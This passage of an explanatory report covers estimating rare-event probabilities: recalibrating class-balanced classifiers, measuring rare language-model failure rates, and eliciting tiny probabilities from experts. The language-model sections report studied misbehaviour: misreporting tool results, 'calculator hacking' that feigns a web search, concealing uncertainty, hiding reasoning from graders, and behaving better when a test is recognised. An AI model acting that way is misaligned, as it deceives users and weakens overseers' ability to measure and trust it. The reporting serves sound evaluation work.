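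SMOTE violates it as well, because synthetic points between real cases may not resemble real cases. When Liu applied the correction to gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE, the ECE did not change significantly (0.090 before, 0.096 after). Refitting the scores to held-out labelled data reduced the ECE to 0.026.

The correction also magnifies errors in very high scores. If an overfitted network gives a site 0.999 when the evidence supports only 0.99, the corrected probability is 50% instead of 9%. A score of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever the prevalence.

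In *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification*, Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues (2025) tested the correction on image networks trained on class-balanced selections from 185,432 images of cells. They report that it improved classification in some cases and worsened it in others, depending on how well the network's features separated the cell types. Their indicator of when to apply the correction was weak, with an AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. They judged the correction by F1, which depends on whether the labels are right, so their results do not show whether the probabilities improved.

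### Recalibrating on labelled data

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature, chosen to give the best logarithmic score on labelled cases the network wasn't trained on. A temperature of 2 turns a score of 0.999 into 0.97, which helps if the network is overconfident about both classes. It can't undo the effect of balanced training. A score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, so it stays at 0.5 at any temperature, when at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 it should become 0.001.

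*Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) trained networks to classify cells from cervical smears, sampling rare classes more often, and then applied temperature scaling. It fitted the temperature on a held-out 15% of each training portion and tested the result on other images, which avoids the misleading estimates of calibration that training data give. But temperature scaling alone does not undo the change in prevalence caused by the sampling.

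Platt scaling rescales the logit and adds a constant to it, so it can correct both faults. When only the prevalence is wrong, the constant is enough. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) sets the constant so that the average corrected score in a labelled pilot sample equals the sample's share of positive cases. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any rising step function, but this flexibility can be harmful when one class is rare. If the lowest-scoring cases in the calibration data are all negative, isotonic regression gives every case with such a low score a probability of exactly zero. If one of these cases later turns out to be positive, the logarithmic score becomes infinite.

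In Liu's experiments, Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, lower than the 0.052 of models trained without resampling. But *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025) found in simulations that recalibration could not always remove the overestimation of risk caused by balancing. Training on the original data avoids this overestimation.

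All these methods need labelled rare cases, so a shortage of data limits them as much as it limits direct estimates of a rare event. A pilot sample of 10,000 sites would contain about ten with the fault, and a count of ten is compatible with a prevalence anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. For a site with a balanced score of 0.9, the corrected probability could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%, so the pilot would not provide enough data to decide whether to buy the safeguard.

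### Calibrating each class separately

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels that is guaranteed to contain the true label in, for example, 90% of cases. The guarantee covers all cases together, so a model can meet it by doing well on the common class while failing on the rare one.

*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) measured the effect for random forests that screen chemical compounds. The prediction sets contained the true label for 89.4% of the rarer class on a nearly balanced dataset, but for only about 39% on Tox21, a much less balanced dataset of toxic compounds. Calibrating each class separately raised the Tox21 figure to 89.4%, but the average set grew from 1.12 to 1.49 labels, so more sets contained both labels. This method needs enough labelled examples of the rare class to calibrate on, and it produces a set of labels instead of the probability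 needed to calculate expected loss.

### Moving the decision threshold

If the organisation only has to decide whether to buy a safeguard, it can leave the scores as they are and change the threshold for buying. The break-even probability of a fault is 1%, which corresponds to a score of 0.91 after balanced training. A threshold of 0.5, the default in much software, would lead it to buy safeguards for sites with a 0.1% chance of the fault.

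Resampling in effect moves the threshold, and much of the benefit that people attribute to resampling comes from this. Intharah and colleagues found that strong tree models scored higher with a tuned threshold and no resampling than with SMOTE on the G-mean, a measure that gives equal weight to accuracy on each class. A threshold needs to be recalculated whenever the safeguard's price, the loss or the prevalence changes.

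Even when a network's scores are not probabilities, we can test a threshold by counting the events that fall below it. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to identify mammograms that radiologists would not need to review. The paper treated the network's outputs only as scores, because balanced sampling had changed the class frequencies. It looked for a threshold that would keep at least 98% of cancers under review, and calculated an exact 99% upper bound on the cancer rate among the cases below that threshold. On 5,997 screening cases from Newfoundland and Labrador, 149 of them with cancer, the network could dismiss 19.7% of cases. If two of the 149 cancers were among those dismissed, the upper bound would be about 0.7%. That may be a useful limit for screening, but it is hundreds of times higher than the 1 in 100,000 at which the safeguard breaks even.

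### When the population changes

A change in the population can make any of these corrections inaccurate. Suppose the organisation acquires older sites and the prevalence of the fault rises to 1 in 500. A balanced score of 0.9 now corresponds to a 1.8% chance of the fault and an expected loss of $1.8 million a year, so the organisation should buy the safeguard at a site where it was previously right not to. The threshold for buying falls from 0.91 to 0.83. If only the prevalence has changed, the organisation can recalculate the probability and the threshold with the formula. If the older sites also have different sensors, the likelihood ratios have changed too, and the organisation needs newly labelled data.

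In the mammography study, the network trained on American and Australian images could dismiss 13.0% of the Newfoundland and Labrador cases at the 98% target, compared with 19.7% when trained on local images.

In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) resampled the test sets of five text-classification tasks to isolate the effect of prevalence. They compared DeBERTa, a language model they trained for each task, with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options the user supplies and needs no task-specific training. Across 50 simulated changes in class frequencies, Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than DeBERTa's on only one task, sorting financial news by sentiment, where the difference was 1.7 percentage points. Jev's errors before any shift were larger than that difference, with an expected calibration error of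 0.095 on the same task and 0.279 on detecting hate speech.

Iqbal and colleagues also tried to correct Jev without labels. The procedure starts from the class frequencies implied by the model's average prediction on earlier data. It then corrects the new predictions, averages them to estimate the new frequencies, and repeats. This reduced the calibration error under shift by 2.7 points for financial news and 1.8 points for hate speech, with no significant effect on the other three tasks. Recalibration on labelled data reduced the error much further. They measured top-label calibration, which checks only the probability given to the most likely class. For the organisation's network, that class would nearly always be "no fault", so the test does not show that a correction without labels would work there.

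### A checklist for reviewers

1. Find the prevalence of the rare class in the training data after any resampling or weighting, in the test data, and in the population that the decision concerns. If they differ, ask for the correction and recalculate one score by hand.
2. Count the rare cases in the test and calibration data. Ten cases leave the prevalence uncertain by almost a factor of two in either direction.
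3. Compare the Brier and logarithmic scores with those of a forecast that gives every case the prevalence. Do not accept a low ECE as evidence on its own.
4. Ask for a reliability diagram of the rare class, with bins narrow enough to separate the probabilities on either side of break-even. Among the highest-scoring cases, compare the number of events the network predicted with the number that occurred.
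5. Check that the analyst split the data before resampling. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications of SMOTE resample first, which can put near-copies of test cases into the training data.
6. Ask why the analyst resampled at all. According to *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, the TRIPOD+AI guideline for reporting clinical prediction models requires a justification for both resampling and recalibration.
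7. Confirm that the analyst used separate data for training, recalibration and testing. If the training was balanced, reject temperature scaling as the only repair.
8. Derive the decision threshold from the break-even probability, and convert it to the same scale as the scores.
9. Work out how far the prevalence would have to move to change the decision, and ask who will notice if it does.

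## Measuring how often a language model fails

A network that rates sites makes one prediction for each site, but a language model may answer millions of different queries a year. Suppose the organisation's engineers ask a language model ten million questions a year about running the sites. It very rarely gives dangerously wrong advice, and 1 in 10,000 of these failures leads to the $100 billion disaster. To decide whether the $1 million safeguard is worth buying, the organisation needs to know the model's failure rate, which is its average probability of failure over all the queries it receives.

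### How volume magnifies an error

If each of n queries fails independently with probability p, the expected number of failures is np, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

For ten million queries a year:

| Failure rate | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% | $0.1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 10% | $1 million |
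| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | $10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | nearly 100% | $100 million |

The safeguard breaks even at a failure rate of 1 in 100 million. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million, declining the safeguard costs the organisation an expected $9 million a year.

The chance of at least one failure is a poor guide at higher failure rates because it cannot exceed 100%. Between the last two rows it rises by about half, while the expected loss rises tenfold. The two quantities are also easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that answers a million queries a day with a failure rate of 1 in a million. A footnote approximates the chance of at least one failure a day as np, the number of queries times the failure rate, which gives 100%. The correct figure is 63%, because the approximation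 works only when np is small.

Direct testing is rarely practical at such rates. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 million takes 300 million test queries without a failure. Even a much higher rate, 10 failures per million queries, takes about ten million queries to measure with a standard error of 10% of the rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) borrows the engineering term "five nines" for this level of reliability, which is 99.999% accuracy. "Three nines", or 99.9%, means 1,000 failures per million. The paper describes this gap as one order of magnitude, although it is two.

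### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same query safely many times and then fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the probability of failure for each test query instead of recording whether one answer was safe. In most of their experiments, they used the model's probability of producing one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling thousands of answers.

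They then estimated how risky the worst query would be in a much larger batch. They converted each probability p into the score −ln(−ln p). According to extreme value theory, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly along a straight line among the highest scores. They fitted this line to the ten riskiest test queries and extended it.

For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 1 in 10⁶, and 1 query in 1,000 has one of at least 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. On a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries:

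| Number of queries | Exponent | Failure probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the test data. If the second probability was ten times too high and should have been 1 in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries should have been about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 60, so it was about fifty times too high. Fitting the line to ten points makes it less sensitive to any single query, but Jones and colleagues still list this sensitivity as a limitation.

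Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% were within one order of magnitude of the truth. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

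The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a lognormal distribution to all the test queries, underestimated it 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It did worse because its fit mostly reflected the ordinary queries. For an organisation choosing a safeguard, overestimating the risk is usually less harmful than underestimating it, but the organisation can't rely on a method with occasional thousandfold errors when the choice is within a factor of ten of break-even.

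The organisation also needs more than the riskiest query's failure probability, because many slightly risky queries can matter more than one very risky query. If the queries have failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues also forecast the probability of at least one failure across up to 500,000 queries. They found that this probability could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure. When they started from 1,000 test queries, their forecasts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to the organisation's ten million would mean extending four orders of magnitude.

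### Sampling from a deliberately altered model

Importance sampling makes failures more common during testing and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues altered a model so that it gave harmful answers more often. They recorded its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, calculated the average difference, and added a multiple of that difference while the model was writing. They then sampled k answers from the altered model and estimated the original model's failure probability as

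(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model would.

Suppose the original model fails on a query 1 time in 10,000 and the altered model fails half the time. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 are harmful. Their average weight is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate of the original model's failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably include no harmful ones.

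The altered model must be reasonably likely to fail in all the ways the original does. Suppose half of the original's failures are of a kind that the altered model produces only 1 time in 100,000. Then 199 out of 200 studies of 500 samples each would miss that kind and estimate about half the true rate. The other study would include one such answer with a weight of 5, and its estimate would be about 100 times too high. The estimates would be right on average, but most would be too low.

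To limit this problem, Angell and colleagues mixed the altered model with the original, or switched back to the original after the first few words. They chose the settings using a tenth of the queries. They tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely word at each step. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling generally matched the rates from these 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

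The comparison with direct sampling cannot go much below a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, because at that rate 10,000 samples contain only one failure on average. The paper reports some much lower estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion, which direct sampling could not check.

Small changes in wording also had large effects on the estimated probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the estimate rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with the riskiest rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will respond when users word the same request differently.

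Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to the queries instead of the answers. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few values. On one problem, 82% of one model's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Over ten rounds, they sampled more heavily from the values that had caused failures, then weighted the results to correct for this. This reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 156, but most reductions were by a factor of less than 10.

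They found that models with similar benchmark scores can differ in reliability. On one problem, two models both scored above 99.9%, but one failed 2.4 times as often as the other (0.061% against 0.025%). When a model had no failures in a million samples, they could only conclude that its failure rate was probably below about 1 in 190,000. The method also depends on knowing which features of a query to vary, which is much easier for a mathematics template than for an open-ended conversation.

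### Sampling in stages of rising severity

Altering a model requires access to its internal workings, which companies often keep private. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, which needs only prompts and responses. The method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones.

The analyst samples 1,000 prompts and scores the severity of each response, for example by its length. The prompts with the top 10% of scores become the starting points for the next stage. The analyst makes small random changes to these prompts, keeps only the changes whose responses still score above the 10% cutoff, and continues until there are 1,000 prompts again. The top 10% of these new responses are in roughly the top 1% overall. The analyst repeats these stages until enough responses pass the severity threshold of interest.

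Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, would write at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. In the last stage, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000, so the estimate was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 responses. The same number of direct samples would have contained about one response that long.

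A model's estimated failure rate depends heavily on which prompts count as typical. RARETRAP draws random numbers and uses a second language model's vocabulary to turn them into strings of 40 tokens. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% when the strings came from its own vocabulary and 0.93% when they came from another model's, a 59-fold difference. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

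The researchers checked RARETRAP against direct sampling in four cases, and its average estimate was within the margin of error each time. They make no claim about its accuracy at much lower probabilities. They tested it only on excessive length and repetition, which both increase gradually. The organisation's model might instead give only sound or disastrous advice, leaving no intermediate stages to guide the search.

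### Replaying real conversations

A company that already has users can test a new model on their conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying information removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. They used the share of replies that showed each behaviour as the forecast of its rate after release.

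OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median error was a factor of 1.5, but errors in the worst cases could be roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for misreporting tool results was 198 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 207, up from 65 for the previous model. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate.

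Williams and colleagues compared replay's forecasts with the assumption that each behaviour would be as common as in the previous model. Replay was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but had a slightly worse average score. An earlier version of the analysis had favoured replay, partly because a copying error put one of the previous model's rates at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Replay was more useful when behaviour changed, beating the assumption on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

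Most of the largest errors arose because the test system did not behave like the real one. The researchers showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced its actual rates. They calculated that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Tools are hard to copy because their results depend on files and websites that change. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original files and past tool results, another model could not tell the replays from the originals.

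According to OpenAI, replay cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it recommends using replay alongside deliberate attempts to make a model fail. If the organisation's model failed at that rate, it would fail 50 times a year, for an expected loss of $500 million, so a replay that found no failures would not justify declining the safeguard.

### Using the estimates in a release decision

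| Method | What it estimates | How far researchers checked it | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Risk in a larger batch of similar queries | Up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set | Whether to delay release or add protections because the forecast is high |
| Altered model | Failure probability for a given query | About 1 in 10,000 | Whether a fix works on known dangerous requests |
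| Rising severity | Failure rate on artificial prompts | Four comparisons with direct sampling | Which of two models fails less on the same prompts |
| Replay | Failure rate in recent conversations | About 1 in 200,000 messages | Whether common failures will increase, and whether new ones have appeared |

None of these methods can show by itself that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 million, but the organisation could combine two of them. Suppose 1 in 10,000 queries in past conversations is a request for a certain kind of dangerous advice, and the organisation estimates by importance sampling that the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of those requests. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 failure in every 100 million queries from this kind of request. Each rate is large enough to measure, though the organisation would have to test many wordings of the request. The result leaves out failures on every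 other kind of query, so it is a minimum for the overall rate and could justify buying the safeguard but not declining it.

### When users change their behaviour

A model's failure rate can rise even if the model stays the same. If engineers start using the model for riskier work, and dangerous queries grow from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 as a result, the failure rate in the last example rises to 1 in 10 million and the expected loss rises from $1 million to $10 million a year.

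Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations, but warn that their results do not show how replay would perform after a large change in what a model can do. People trying to misuse a model create a further problem, because they can look for new requests as soon as the old ones stop working.

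Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether much older conversations could be used to forecast failure rates. They replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with five recent OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts were within roughly one order of magnitude of the real rates. But WildChat contains little tool use and few longer tasks, and for the six behaviours most relevant to these, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. An outside evaluator could use such data to study ordinary chat, but should not rely on it for a model that acts on its own.

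### Mistakes by automated graders

People can't read millions of answers, so all these methods normally need an automated grader. False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 good answers. It will report about 11 failures per 100,000 answers, and about ten of them will be false. An organisation can correct this by having people check the flagged answers, since there are few of them. Missed failures are harder to find because they are mixed in with all the answers the grader passed.

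Importance sampling can magnify the effect of a false alarm. In the earlier example, half of the altered model's answers are harmless, and each has a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly flags one of them, the estimate rises by 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times the true failure probability.

The accuracy figures for replay don't include the grader's mistakes. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, so if it had missed half of all failures both times, the forecasts would still have looked accurate. They had validated their graders in earlier work, but they note that detecting deception often depends on reading the model's written reasoning. Future models might leave important steps out of that reasoning or learn to disguise them. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to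 4.0, but errors for one behaviour, concealing uncertainty, roughly tripled.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users, which would make any estimate of its failure rate from the test too low. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations.

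They also measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This happened in 0.018% of real conversations and in between 1.2% and 26.8% of the samples from two groups of alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

Replay therefore gives a model far fewer clues that it is being tested than conventional tests do, but this is less reassuring for very rare failures. A model might misbehave in only 1 in 10 million conversations, when it is especially confident that nobody is testing it. Those cases would not visibly change the overall recognition rates, and a replay of a million conversations would probably include none of them.

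## Asking people for a very small probability

When an organisation has no failures to count and no system to test, it has to ask people. In expert elicitation, an analyst defines the event and the period, gives the experts background material, and asks each of them privately for a probability. The experts then compare their reasons and answer again, and the analyst combines the answers.

This procedure is harder to use for small probabilities. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to get several thousand probabilities about oesophageal cancer from medical specialists. One method had them mark their answers on a horizontal line labeled 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists felt that the line gave them little to go by, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. On a line 10 centimeters long, 1 in a million would be a ten-thousandth of a millimeter from the end. Another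 method asked how many of 100 patients would show some characteristic, so the smallest whole-number answer above zero was 1%. A third asked them to choose between lotteries, many of which they found hard to imagine because the situations were so rare.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Calibration can't expose a tenfold error in a handful of very small probabilities, so researchers have looked for other ways to reward good answers. In their 2022 paper on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), Karger and colleagues proposed adding "intersubjective" measures, such as how well someone predicts other people's forecasts.

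Ezra Karger describes a test of this idea in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His team divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One group received no reward for accuracy, another earned money for being close to the truth, and the last earned money for predicting what a set of superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. But the questions resolved soon, and superforecasters have a good record on questions of that kind. If the superforecasters were wrong by a factor of ten about a disaster, paying people to predict their answers would reward repeating the error.

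### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest study of such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The experts worked on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or biological risks. They were volunteers who could spare four months, and about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which is strongly interested in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public.

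The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the accompanying report give these median probabilities:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% |

The superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the experts gave a 20% chance.

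The forecasters disagreed far more than the medians suggest. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. The AI experts disagreed less, and nearly all of their estimates were between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the estimates at the 95th and 5th percentiles, leaving out answers of exactly zero. The higher estimate was 66,500 to 489,000 times the lower, depending on the category of risk. The confidence intervals around the medians were much narrower. For the superforecasters' estimate of total extinction risk, the upper end was only about twice the lower. Such an interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of superforecasters, and a large group can have a stable median even if its members disagree widely.

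The organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments and expected their estimates to converge. On extinction from AI, the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38% and the experts' from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Persuasion may not explain the change, since the news changed during the tournament and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

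*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. Participants with the strongest concerns about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation, because in a later project 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on AI risk, and one side still put it near 25% and the other near 0.1%.

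Some of the shorter-range questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on 38 questions, and that accuracy was not significantly correlated with beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

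### The same question as "1 in X"

The Institute then asked the public again, using a different form of the question. Participants first saw ten known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning during their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

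If the organisation's staff gave yearly probabilities for the $100 billion disaster that matched the two answers for AI, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year in the first format and about $3,300 a year in the second. The safeguard would look like an obvious bargain or a waste of money depending only on how the question was asked.

One explanation is that people answering in percentages tend to choose numbers from 1 to 99, because anything smaller requires decimals. Someone who thinks a risk is remote may write 1% or 2% to mean "very unlikely". Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction and put the chance at about 15%. People also generally see a risk as smaller when it is given as a percentage than as a frequency, such as 5 in every 100, according to *Communication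 of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone with a vague sense of danger might therefore choose a larger number when answering in percentages than in frequencies.

The examples could instead have lowered the answers. When the researchers removed the lowest examples and repeated the survey, several participants chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger notes that these people may have been badly calibrated, or may only have meant that the risk was very low. In the second case, their answers depended more on which numbers were listed than on how likely they thought the event was.

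The survey changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. A reader of the Institute's announcement suggested a better test, in which some people would answer in percentages after seeing rare examples and others would answer as "1 in X" after seeing common ones. The second set of answers also isn't necessarily accurate, because a median of 1 in 30 million is a very confident claim about a technology with no comparable history.

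Karger said in 2024 that the Institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Many superforecasters wrote percentages far below 1%, which gives this some support. The experts' medians of 3% and 6% were close to the public's, so there is more reason to doubt their answers than the superforecasters'. Even a hundredfold reduction would turn 3% into about 1 in 3,300. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that the design of a question shifted people's reported beliefs in laboratory tasks, sports betting and official surveys of inflation expectations, even when they had a financial incentive to report honestly.

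### Telling one tiny probability from another

If people don't distinguish between very small probabilities, their answers would be unstable in any format. In *Human decision making in black swan situations*, Perfors and Van Dam (2018) tested this with a game. Each of 519 participants started with points worth 30 to 70 cents and chose between two options. In one version, the riskier option had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything and the other had no such risk. People slightly preferred the safe option. In the other version, the chance of losing everything was 1 in 10,000 for one option and 15 in 10,000 for the other. A clear majority chose the riskier option, which offered larger gains.

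The number of points at stake made no detectable difference, although the safer option had the higher expected value for anyone with more than 5,000. Perfors and Van Dam then ran the game with 485 new participants and made the chances of losing everything ten times higher, so the safer option was clearly better for everyone. When both options carried a risk, more people still chose the riskier one for a single game. Participants setting a strategy for 2,000 games showed no clear preference, even though always choosing the safer option would have earned about 2,600 more points on average.

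People seemed to notice whether they could lose everything, but to pay little attention to how large that risk was. A factor of 15 is more than the gap between 1 in a million and the safeguard's break-even point. However, the participants could lose at most 70 cents, and because they chose between gambles, the experiment doesn't show what probabilities they would have stated.

Trained forecasters may do better. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who studied geopolitical forecasts with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise numbers improved accuracy most on very rare events such as mass atrocities. But mass atrocities happen often enough for researchers to score the forecasts. In their exchange, Taleb and Tetlock left open how far this skill extends toward probabilities of 1 in a million.

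### Described and experienced risks

Perfors and Van Dam review a large body of research in which people give small probabilities too much weight when they read a description of them and too little when they learn them from experience.

Small samples explain much of the neglect. If a plant has a 1 in 100 chance of a certain kind of accident each year, an engineer who works there for 30 years has a 74% chance of never seeing one. Judging from experience alone, that engineer would put the probability at zero. An engineer who had seen one accident in that time would put it at 1 in 30 per year, more than three times the true rate. For a 1 in a million event, almost everyone would estimate zero from experience.

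Beliefs and behaviour can also move in opposite directions. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reports that immediately after a suicide bombing, people thought the risk of another had fallen but acted more cautiously. An analyst therefore can't safely infer people's beliefs from their precautions.

Asking people for a probability turns a risk they know from experience into one they know from a description. Morris calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because people who normally treat a tiny probability as zero tend to exaggerate it once asked to think about it. An organisation that asks its operators how likely a disaster is may get too high a figure, even if those operators behave in their daily work as if the disaster were impossible.

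### Wording the question

The organisation can ask for the same probability in two formats and have people reconcile any difference, since the format should not change the answer. When it compares risks, it should use the same denominator, as in "10 in a million" and "1 in a million". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns that people may otherwise think 1 in 700 is a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. A reader of Morris's post suggested asking for the order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and then narrowing it down.

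Known risks can help people estimate an unfamiliar one. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure of 1 in 300,000 for lightning, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's answer, and the comparison helped because she knew something about both dangers. Few people could make the same comparison between an unprecedented disaster and a lightning strike.

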